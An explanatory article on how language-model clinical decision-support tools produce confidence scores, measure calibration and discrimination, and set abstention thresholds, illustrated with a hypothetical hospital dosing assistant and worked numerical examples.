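# Confidence Tiers and Abstention in Language-Model Decision Support

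## How a tiered decision-support system works

Decision-support software informs decisions that people still make themselves. Hospitals have long used simple forms of it, such as alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. A newer kind uses a language model to answer questions in ordinary prose. It covers far more topics than a list of alerts but is harder to check, because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. Designers have two main remedies. They can sort answers into a few ordered confidence tiers, such as high, medium and low, so that readers know which answers to rely on. They can also have the system abstain, or give no answer, when it lacks sufficient confidence or evidence.

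Our example is an imaginary hospital assistant that answers clinicians' questions about drug doses. Similar systems have been studied. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, studied a system for hospital patients with pneumonia. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* presents DrugGPT, a model linked to clinical reference databases and tested on tasks that include dose recommendation.

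### The model and its documents

The assistant is built on a language model, a large neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The network's parameters, or weights, are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, they come to hold a great deal of information about the world, as *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications* explains. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state from those numbers alone, without consulting a document. It probably includes the usual adult dose of paracetamol, and perhaps also a dose that a guideline committee withdrew years ago, with no date or page reference for either.

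Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents to use when answering a question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) connected a small language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages. For each question, a retriever fetched the best-matching passages, and the model generated an answer with both the question and the passages as input. Users could update the system's knowledge by replacing the index, without retraining the model. A hospital could do the same to replace last year's guideline with this year's.

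A model with retrieval can still answer from its parametric knowledge. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it. That model is tiny by present standards, and today's models presumably do this more often. So an answer shown with documents may not have come from them. *Sufficient context* is retrieved text that contains enough information to answer the question. A *fallback answer* is one the model gives from its weights when retrieval does not supply sufficient context.

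### One query from start to finish

Suppose an emergency doctor is treating an adult with septic shock, in which infection drives blood pressure dangerously low, and asks the assistant how much intravenous fluid to give in the first three hours. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* (Araghi, 2026) treats fluid as a drug, the most commonly used in septic shock and among those that doctors dose least precisely.

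The assistant first searches the hospital's library of guidelines. If the search succeeds, it finds the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guideline (2026), which recommends at least 30 mL of crystalloid (a salt solution) per kilogram of body weight. The model then drafts an answer from that passage. For a 70 kg patient, the draft gives a minimum dose of 2,100 mL, with a note to use adjusted or ideal weight if the patient's body mass index is above 30.

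The system then gives the answer a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The model picks each token based on the tokens before it, and Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that nothing it computes in this process is the probability that the whole answer is correct. The system therefore needs another method to produce the score, such as reading the model's internal state or asking the model to rate its own answer. Suppose the score is 0.93.

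The assistant compares that number with its thresholds, the minimum scores the hospital has set for each tier. Suppose they are 0.90 for high, 0.70 for medium and 0.50 for low. The number meets the high threshold, so the assistant shows the answer with a "high confidence" label and a link to the guideline. With a score of 0.75, the same answer would have been labeled "medium confidence". With a score of 0.41, the doctor would have seen no dose, only a notice that the assistant could not answer reliably.

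Then the doctor decides. The guideline panel asks clinicians to fit the first volume of fluid to the patient, and a patient whose lungs are already filling may need less. The doctor's decision separates decision support from automation. The system that Alves and Vermeersch study acts without review on every answer above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. With the dosing assistant, a doctor decides every dose, so a label helps only if the doctor treats a "low" answer differently from a "high" one. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on each answer as much as its actual reliability warrants. This can fail through overreliance, which is following wrong advice, or underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

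### Calibration and discrimination

People often confuse two properties of a good confidence score, calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated when they match outcomes, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. In medicine, *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* links overconfidence to unsafe recommendations and underconfidence to lost usefulness and trust. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

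Imagine that the assistant answers ten dosing questions, six of them correctly, and that three scoring methods rate the same ten answers.

| Scoring method | Six correct answers | Four wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | all 0.60 | all 0.60 | yes | 0.50 |
| Inflated | all 0.99 | all 0.90 | no | 1.00 |
| Mixed | four at 0.80, two at 0.40 | one at 0.80, three at 0.40 | yes | 0.71 |

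The flat score is perfectly calibrated, since it puts 60% on answers of which 60% are correct, and it is useless. Any threshold either lets all ten answers through or blocks all ten. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same constant 0.6 to make the point. The inflated score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.95 would sort them without a single mistake. But a doctor who reads 0.90 as "right nine times in ten" will come to grief on all four of those answers. (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) works through a two-answer version of both cases.)

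Inflated scores are easier to fix than scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. With enough past answers whose outcomes are known, an engineer can map 0.99 to nearly 1 and 0.90 to nearly 0. Alves and Vermeersch note that such remapping can't fix the second problem, because a mapping that preserves order doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

Real scores look more like the mixed one. With a threshold of 0.70, the assistant answers five of the ten questions, so its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 50%. One of those five answers is wrong, so its selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong, is 20%, down from 40% with no threshold. But the threshold also withholds two correct doses from the doctor. Yona and colleagues found a larger loss when they simulated a well-calibrated score with the same AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate from 25% to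 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

In real measurements as well as toy examples, a scoring method can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly. Alves and Vermeersch compared scoring methods on 10,705 answers from a small language model. When the model stated its own confidence, the scores missed the actual accuracy by only 0.07 on average, which tied for the best in the comparison. But those scores took just eight distinct values and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that read the model's internal state was off by 0.22 but had the best discrimination, with an AUROC of about 0.88. Anyone who chose by calibration alone would have picked the wrong method for setting a threshold. The study used one 2-billion-parameter model and questions that mostly test reading comprehension, so it shows that the problem is real but is only weak evidence of how the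 methods rank in general.

### What "high confidence" can mean

So far "confidence" has meant the probability that the answer is correct. A doctor who sees the word on a screen may well think it describes how good the medical evidence is, or that it means a source backs the dose. The fluid question is an example where these meanings differ.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign grades the certainty of the evidence behind its recommendations from high to very low, and it grades the evidence for 30 mL/kg as low. If the assistant has the guideline text in view and writes that the guideline suggests at least 30 mL/kg on low-certainty evidence, that sentence is almost certainly correct and may deserve a score of 0.97. A bare "high confidence" label next to the dose would be accurate about whether the assistant reported the guideline correctly, but badly misleading about the strength of the evidence.

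Strong evidence does not guarantee truth either. The clinical claims in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) include 395 once-standard practices that a randomized trial later overturned. Tayebi Arasteh also asked 22 open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) to rate the strength of evidence for claims on a four-level scale. Six returned no usable ratings without examples to copy. The rest had a median accuracy of 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

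That result needs some caution, because about 96% of the graded claims came from single trials that an automatic procedure had sorted into bands by relative quality. A model can hardly infer those bands from one sentence. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity did reach 47%, but it had over 14,000 graded claims to learn from. A hospital need not depend on the model to infer the grade, since the guideline prints it next to the dose and the assistant can copy it.

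Whether a source supports the answer is a separate question. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give an exact test: a statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the source, the statement holds. The test does not establish whether the source is right. For the fluid dose, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests *at least* 30 mL/kg, while a 2025 European guideline described by Araghi suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg. The assistant will therefore present the same figure as a minimum or a maximum depending on which document the retriever fetches, and a source will fully support the answer in either case.

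A link to a source does not guarantee that the source supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation and intended action. It cites an evaluation in which answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when they came from models with retrieval.

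These distinctions affect when a system should withhold an answer. In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) comment on a system that drafts clinical recommendations. They argue that it should report the certainty of the evidence separately from the model's own confidence, and that it should hand a question to a person when the model's confidence is low, not just because the evidence is weak. They did not test this proposal, but the sepsis guideline offers reasonable support for it. Its panel recommends giving antibiotics for septic shock, ideally within an hour of recognizing it, even though it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. An assistant that withheld answers whenever the evidence was weak would not give doctors this urgent advice.

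### Abstention, deferral and refusal

Researchers do not use these words consistently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query. This includes cases where nobody could answer the question, where the model's confidence in its answer is too low, and where the answer could compromise safety, privacy or other human values.

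In a dosing tool, it is useful to distinguish refusal from abstention. Abstention in the narrower sense means declining because confidence or evidence falls short, while refusal means declining because of what someone could do with the answer. Suppose someone asks what dose of a heart drug would kill an adult. The model may have the right figure and a confidence score of 0.98. If it declines because the answer could be used to harm someone, changing the confidence threshold will not affect that decision. A hospital that logs both refusals and abstentions as "no answer" cannot tell whether its threshold is too strict or its safety filter is blocking questions from toxicologists.

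An assistant that defers sends the question to a person, such as the on-call pharmacist, perhaps with the draft and the documents attached, whereas one that merely abstains leaves the doctor to look elsewhere. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) mentions another option, which is to widen the search before giving up. Deferral takes up somebody's time, so a hospital with one pharmacist at night can defer fewer questions than one with five. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a test of a diagnostic system that can pass cases to a clinician, reflects this demand on staff time by measuring coverage as the share of cases that the system keeps without review.

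Anyone who builds such an assistant has to decide when it should show an answer, since a threshold strict enough to stop wrong doses will usually hide some correct ones. They also have to decide whether it may answer from parametric knowledge, without a source, when retrieval finds too little. Finally, they have to find out whether the labels change what doctors do, or whether doctors follow a "low" answer as readily as a "high" one.

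## Where the confidence score comes from

The dosing assistant gave its answer about fluid a confidence score of 0.93. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts the existing methods for producing such scores into four families: reading token probabilities, comparing repeated answers, training a classifier on the model's internal activity, and asking the model to rate its confidence. A system with retrieval can also check the answer against the documents it fetched.

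The sources a hospital can use for a confidence score depend on its model. Companies that sell access to closed models often return only text, while a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can also see the model's probabilities and internal activity.

| Method | Needs the model's internals? | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | yes, at least the probabilities | almost none |
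| Stated number or phrase | no | a few more tokens, or one more call |
| Agreement across samples | no | one full answer per extra sample |
| Classifier on activations | yes | usually a second pass, plus graded answers for training |
| Check against retrieved text | no | one call to a checking model |

### Token probabilities

Before each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. This method takes the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the answer and combines them. Multiplying them gives the probability of that exact string, which makes every long answer look unlikely, so engineers usually correct for length:

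$$\tilde{P} = \left(\prod_{l=1}^{L} P(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x)\right)^{1/L}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *s* with index *l* is the *l*-th token of the answer, and *L* is the number of tokens. Suppose the assistant writes "30 mL/kg" in four tokens with probabilities 0.80, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. The formula gives 0.94, which nearly hides the doubt about the one token that carries the dose. One unusual word can also lower the score of an otherwise secure answer, as Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*.

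A more basic problem is that the formula measures how likely the wording is. "30 mL/kg" and "2,100 mL for this patient" split the probability between them, even though they recommend the same dose for a 70 kg patient. Multiple-choice tests avoid this because the score can be the probability of the chosen letter, but doctors don't ask questions in that format.

### A stated number or phrase

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requests a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer and explains that, with four options, 25 means a random guess. Dividing by 100 gives the score. A designer can also have the model choose a phrase such as "highly likely" and assign each phrase a number afterwards. Both methods work with any model, but the stated confidence is generated text like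 the rest of the answer, and ordinary training does not ensure that it matches how often the model is right.

In medicine, models' stated confidence has often not matched their accuracy. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings. The models had to spread 100 points of confidence over the four options. Across the 12 models, mean confidence was 76.1% on correct answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The widest gap was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, and Qwen2-7B stated higher confidence when it was wrong. The weaker models also tended to state higher confidence. With gaps that small, no confidence threshold could do much to separate correct answers from wrong ones. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, though, so these results describe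 older models better than current ones.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. With the questions intact, GPT-5 got 83% right, and its stated confidence averaged 81%. The researchers then replaced the correct option in every question with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

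| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean stated confidence | Mean token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 0.69 | not available |
| Llama-3-8B | 16% | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 1.00 | 0.66 |

For the two small open-weight models, the token probabilities indicated uncertainty that was missing from the stated confidence. Llama's token probability of 0.28 was barely above the 0.25 of an even split among four options, yet the model stated 97% confidence. For the GPT-4o models, the token probabilities were no lower than the stated confidence, so using them instead would not have helped. GPT-5's stated confidence did fall, but only to 0.69, and OpenAI's interface gave no token probabilities to compare it with.

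The test is a little unfair. The questions still contained all their clinical details, and only the right choice was missing, so a doctor might reasonably have picked the closest option left. It is harder to excuse doing so with 97% confidence. (Whether a model declines when its own score is low is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

### Agreement across repeated samples

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. This method samples *K* answers to the question and uses the share that match the most common answer as the score. The system first has to group answers that mean the same thing, usually with another model as the judge. The reason for grouping, as described in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is that uncertainty in language should often be measured over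 meanings, not exact strings.

Suppose the assistant answers the fluid question ten times. Seven answers amount to 30 mL/kg in various wordings, two say 20 and one says 10. The agreement score is 0.7. *Semantic entropy* uses the same groups but takes account of how the disagreement spreads. In its simplest form, with *p* for the share of samples in each group *c*, it is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

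The ten answers have an entropy of 0.80. If all ten had recommended the same dose, the entropy would be 0. Without grouping, ten different wordings of that one dose would score 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. High entropy means low confidence, and the value can exceed 1, so the system has to convert it before comparing it with a threshold. Grouping also has to separate answers that differ in details a general-purpose judge might overlook, such as milligrams versus micrograms.

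Agreement between samples typically fails as a confidence score when the model makes the same mistake consistently. If the model learned a withdrawn dose from thousands of old web pages, all ten samples may repeat it. Retrieval doesn't fix this, because the samples are usually generated from the same documents.

Each extra sample also requires generating a full answer, which matters most for reasoning models because they write out long reasoning before they answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra samples help, using three open-weight reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. On 818 health questions, the confidence stated in a single sample had an AUROC of 0.70. Agreement across eight samples reached 0.72, a small gain for eight times the computation. But averaging the agreement score with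 the stated confidence gave 0.76 with only two samples, and 0.78 with eight.

That gain takes little extra computation and is also possible with closed models. If two samples agree (1.0) and their stated confidences are 0.90 and 0.82, the combined score is 0.93. The assistant could have arrived at its number this way. An AUROC of 0.76 still means that a wrong answer outranks a correct one in about a quarter of comparisons.

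### A classifier on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activations hold more detail than the final probabilities, and a small separate model can learn which patterns in them tend to accompany mistakes. Training this second model requires past answers that someone has graded.

Huang and colleagues built such a classifier at Capital One, a US bank, for a retrieval system that helps customer-support staff. Subject experts graded a sample of the system's answers. For each graded answer, the researchers ran the question, documents and answer back through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded one layer's activations at every token of the answer, and fed that sequence to a small recurrent network. The network outputs a probability that the answer is correct. An extra term in the training loss penalizes any difference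 between average confidence and average accuracy.

| Method, on the bank's answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Check against retrieved text, off the shelf | 0.590 |
| Check against retrieved text, tuned on the bank's data | 0.634 |
| Token probabilities | 0.663 |
| Activation classifier without the extra term | 0.741 |
| Activation classifier with the extra term | 0.772 |

The bank's system was right 90% of the time before any filtering. Hiding the 30% of answers that scored below 0.5 raised accuracy among the remaining answers to 95%, but it also hid 27% of the correct answers. The second pass added about 0.2 seconds using activations from the last layer, or 0.14 seconds using the middle layer.

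Alves and Vermeersch also found that a classifier of this kind was best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both studies used small models, and the bank can't release its data, so nobody else can check its result. The classifier works only with the model it was trained on, so a hospital that upgrades its model has to collect activations and train the classifier again. It may also have to pay pharmacists to grade a new batch of answers.

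### A check against the retrieved text

In the last method, a separate checking model estimates whether the retrieved passages support the answer. The bank's test used a checker made by Vectara. The checker needs only the answer from the model that wrote it, and its output is easy to explain to a doctor.

Checking whether the passages support the answer surprisingly came last in the bank's comparison. The documents there had passed legal and expert review, so an answer that they supported should usually have been right. The likely reason is that a passage about something slightly different from the question can support a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues describe a question about the payment deadline for one type of card that retrieves near-identical documents for several subtypes. An answer taken from the wrong document is still fully supported. In the dosing assistant, a children's dose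 quoted accurately for an adult would pass the same check. The check is also different from asking whether the passages contain enough to answer the question, which comes up again when retrieval fails.

A large general-purpose model can also do the checking and state its confidence in the verdict. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges. The newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave verdicts that were more consistent with their stated confidence. However, a verdict can be wrong about the document even when it is perfectly consistent with the judge's stated confidence.

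### Measuring how good a score is

Researchers mostly rely on three measures. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin *B*, it compares the average score with the share of answers that were correct, and then averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

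The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between each score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. If an answer's true chance of being correct is *q* and the system reports *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

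To compute the third measure, AUROC, researchers compare every correct answer in the set *C* with every wrong one in the set *W*, counting a win as 1 and a tie as one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\right)$$

The ten dosing answers from the previous section, six correct and four wrong, show how the measures can disagree.

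| Scoring method | Scores of correct answers | Scores of wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | all 0.60 | all 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | all 0.99 | all 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | four at 0.80, two at 0.40 | one at 0.80, three at 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

For the mixed scores, the correct answer scores higher in 12 of the 6 × 4 = 24 comparisons and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half a win gives 17/24, or 0.71. For the inflated scores, the six correct answers are each off by 0.01 and the four wrong ones by 0.90, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.366.

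The inflated method is the only one that ranks every answer correctly, but it has the worst Brier score, behind even the useless flat method.

ECE also depends on the bins. If 0.90 and 0.99 share a bin, the inflated ECE drops from 0.366 to 0.354. Binning differs more than that between real studies, since some use bins of equal width and others use bins with equal numbers of answers. Comparing ECEs from different papers is therefore a poor way to compare their methods.

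### Recalibration

Recalibration uses held-out data, meaning graded answers that were not used to build the score. For the dosing assistant, pharmacists might mark several hundred past answers as right or wrong. An engineer then fits a function that converts each raw score into one that better matches how often answers with that score are right.

*Temperature scaling* fits one number, *T*. It converts the score to log-odds, divides by *T* and converts back:

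$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). With *T* = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.90 becomes 0.75. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, multiplying the log-odds by one and adding the other, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. *Isotonic regression* assumes no formula. It sorts the answers by score and fits a staircase that never goes down, merging neighboring steps wherever the answers with higher scores turned out to be right less often. It can follow odd shapes but needs more data, because with few answers the steps mostly reflect luck.

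Isotonic regression, applied to the ten answers, turns the inflated scores into 1 and 0, and both the ECE and the Brier score fall to zero. It leaves the flat scores at 0.60, because a function of the score alone must map equal scores to the same value. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive multiplier) preserve the order of the answers, so they can't improve discrimination, as Alves and Vermeersch noted. Isotonic regression can merge scores into ties, which may change the AUROC slightly. Better discrimination requires new information, such as a second sample or the activations.

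Guo and colleagues show this limit in the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 questions that require combining facts. Scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, but the share of wrong answers scoring above 0.5 fell only from 89% to 69%. Choosing a separate temperature for each answer, using features such as its length, reduced that share only to 53%.

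### Training a model to state better numbers

Guo and colleagues then changed the model itself using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. The model answered a question and stated a confidence *p*. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² if the answer was correct and −*p*² if it was wrong. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 received −0.81, compared with −0.04 at a confidence of 0.2.

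This reward is the negative Brier score, plus 1 point if the answer is correct. If the model states confidence *p* and is right with probability *q*, the expected reward is 2*qp* − *p*², which is highest at *p* = *q*. The model therefore earns more by answering correctly and by stating its chance of being right accurately.

| Llama-3-8B, stated confidence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
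| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |

Because the model was so overconfident, lowering every confidence score would have produced much of this. But the training also made the scores better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Before training, mean confidence was only 0.09 higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. After training, it was 0.16 to 0.36 higher on each of five question sets. On the 500 questions where temperature scaling had left 69% of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5, training reduced that share to 3%.

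The results were uneven, though. On TriviaQA, a set of fairly easy trivia questions, the ECE fell only from 0.242 to 0.211. The trained model got 68% of those questions right but stated an average confidence of about 0.48, so it had gone from overconfident to underconfident. A dosing assistant trained mostly on hard questions could also become underconfident and label routine doses "medium". Training also requires the model's weights, which rules it out for most hospitals that rent a closed model. It is not yet clear that the gains would be as large for a much bigger model that starts out better calibrated.

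### Stated confidence since 2023

The idea of asking a model how confident it is comes largely from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). At the time, there was evidence that training chatbots on human feedback damaged the calibration of their token probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia, science questions and questions built around common misconceptions. Closed models did not reveal their probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten samples grouped by meaning. For those models, they were therefore comparing stated confidence with how often the samples agreed.

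Stated confidence usually had a lower calibration error than agreement. For GPT-4 on trivia, the error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for agreement. On the misconception questions, the figures were 0.350 and 0.445, both still very high. Having GPT-4 list four candidate answers with a probability for each reduced the stated-confidence error on those questions to 0.198. The advantage of stated confidence was mainly in calibration, as agreement was slightly better at ranking GPT-4's trivia answers by how likely they were to be correct.

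Later work has both strengthened and weakened the case for just asking a model for its confidence. The best models have improved. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words in famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

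| | Accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The human row comes from one person with internet access and a minute per question, so it is only a rough reference point. Flash-Lite's result matters more for buyers. It is a cheap model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its confidence scores were worse than having none. A hospital that switches to a smaller model to save money can't assume that the confidence scores will still be reliable.

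Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models a short quiz on reading charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tied for the best Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*, got 84% right, though its stated confidence averaged 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost perfectly calibrated, with 98% confidence and 97% accuracy. But on harder questions about a folder of financial documents, its accuracy fell to 83%, and to 79% when the folder also held irrelevant files. Sánchez reports that confidence on these questions was the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The samples are small (34 chart questions and 41 document questions, with repeats), and an audit found that some conclusions depended on the automatic grader. Still, a hospital should grade its own assistant's dosing answers before it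 trusts a published calibration figure.

Long tasks are harder still. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read complete records of multi-step jobs that other models had attempted with software tools, and stated the probability that each job had succeeded. Across three sets of tasks, its ECE ranged from 0.20 to 0.58 and its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.57, close to chance. On the software-engineering tasks, token probabilities from a second, open-weight model had an ECE of only 0.10. Like the flat score in the toy example, they had a low ECE because their average, 0.69, was close to the overall success rate of 73%, but their AUROC of 0.47 was no better than chance.

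King and colleagues got better results by splitting "the job succeeded" into smaller claims, having a model rate each one against the relevant part of the record, and multiplying the ratings. For a dose, the claims might be that the guideline fits this patient, that the assistant copied the figure correctly and that the arithmetic is right. Three claims rated 0.90 each give 0.73, but this assumes that their errors are independent, which they may not be. When a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model did the rating, the ECE fell to between 0.09 and 0.13 at a cost of 4 to 7 cents per job, but the AUROC reached only 0.57 to 0.65.

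Most dosing questions are closer to exam questions than to these long tasks. But a question that involves body weight, kidney function and two conflicting guidelines starts to resemble a long task, and doctors are most likely to want help with questions like that.

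## Setting the minimum confidence threshold

To use a score such as 0.93 from the dosing assistant, the hospital must first decide how high a score must be before a doctor sees the answer. That threshold depends on how much harm a wrong dose does compared with the good a right one does. It also depends on how many graded answers the hospital has, because a threshold can look safe on a few hundred past answers by chance.

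### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, showing it is worth, on average,

$$p - (1-p)L$$

The assistant should show the answer when this is above zero, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, *L* is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. If the harm is three times the good, *L* is 3 and the threshold is 0.75.

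Engineers call the choice to abstain a "reject option." *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based version to Chow, who published in 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition.

Solving the formula for *L* gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so anyone who proposes a threshold *t* of 0.99 is treating the harm of one wrong dose as equal to the benefit of 99 right ones. That may be reasonable for chemotherapy but excessive for a mild laxative, so a single threshold for every drug is probably a mistake.

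Abstaining may also do harm, since the doctor loses time or looks the dose up in a less reliable source. If each abstention loses *c* points, the threshold becomes (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 9 and *c* = 1, it drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

All of this assumes the score is the true probability of being correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and with language models the errors can be large. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,816 English medical exam questions. Its confidence was above 0.99 on 69% of them, but only 66% of those answers were correct. A threshold of 0.9 on the raw scores would have let through many wrong answers. After temperature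 scaling, the scores ran from about 0.27 to 0.83, so the same threshold would have blocked every answer. A hospital should recalibrate its scores before applying the formula, or skip the formula and choose the threshold from graded answers.

### A worked example with 1,000 answers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, pharmacists have graded 1,000 of the assistant's past answers. Accuracy falls as the confidence score falls, as it usually does.

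| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Worth showing if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 500 | 480 | 96% | 24 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250 | 200 | 80% | 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 150 | 90 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.43 |

The last column shows the number of correct answers in each band divided by the number of wrong ones. In the top band, 480 correct answers at one point each outweigh 20 wrong ones as long as each wrong answer loses less than 24 points.

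The hospital can now work out what would have happened at each threshold.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Selective error | Total value, *L* = 9 | Total value, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 20 | 4.0% | 300 | 420 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 70 | 9.3% | 50 | 470 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 130 | 14.4% | −400 | 380 |
| None | 100% | 200 | 20.0% | −1,000 | 200 |

With *L* = 9, the best of these thresholds is 0.9, as the formula predicts. With *L* = 3, the best is 0.7, although the formula gives 0.75. That value falls inside a band, so the hospital would need finer data to see whether the answers between 0.70 and 0.75 are worth showing.

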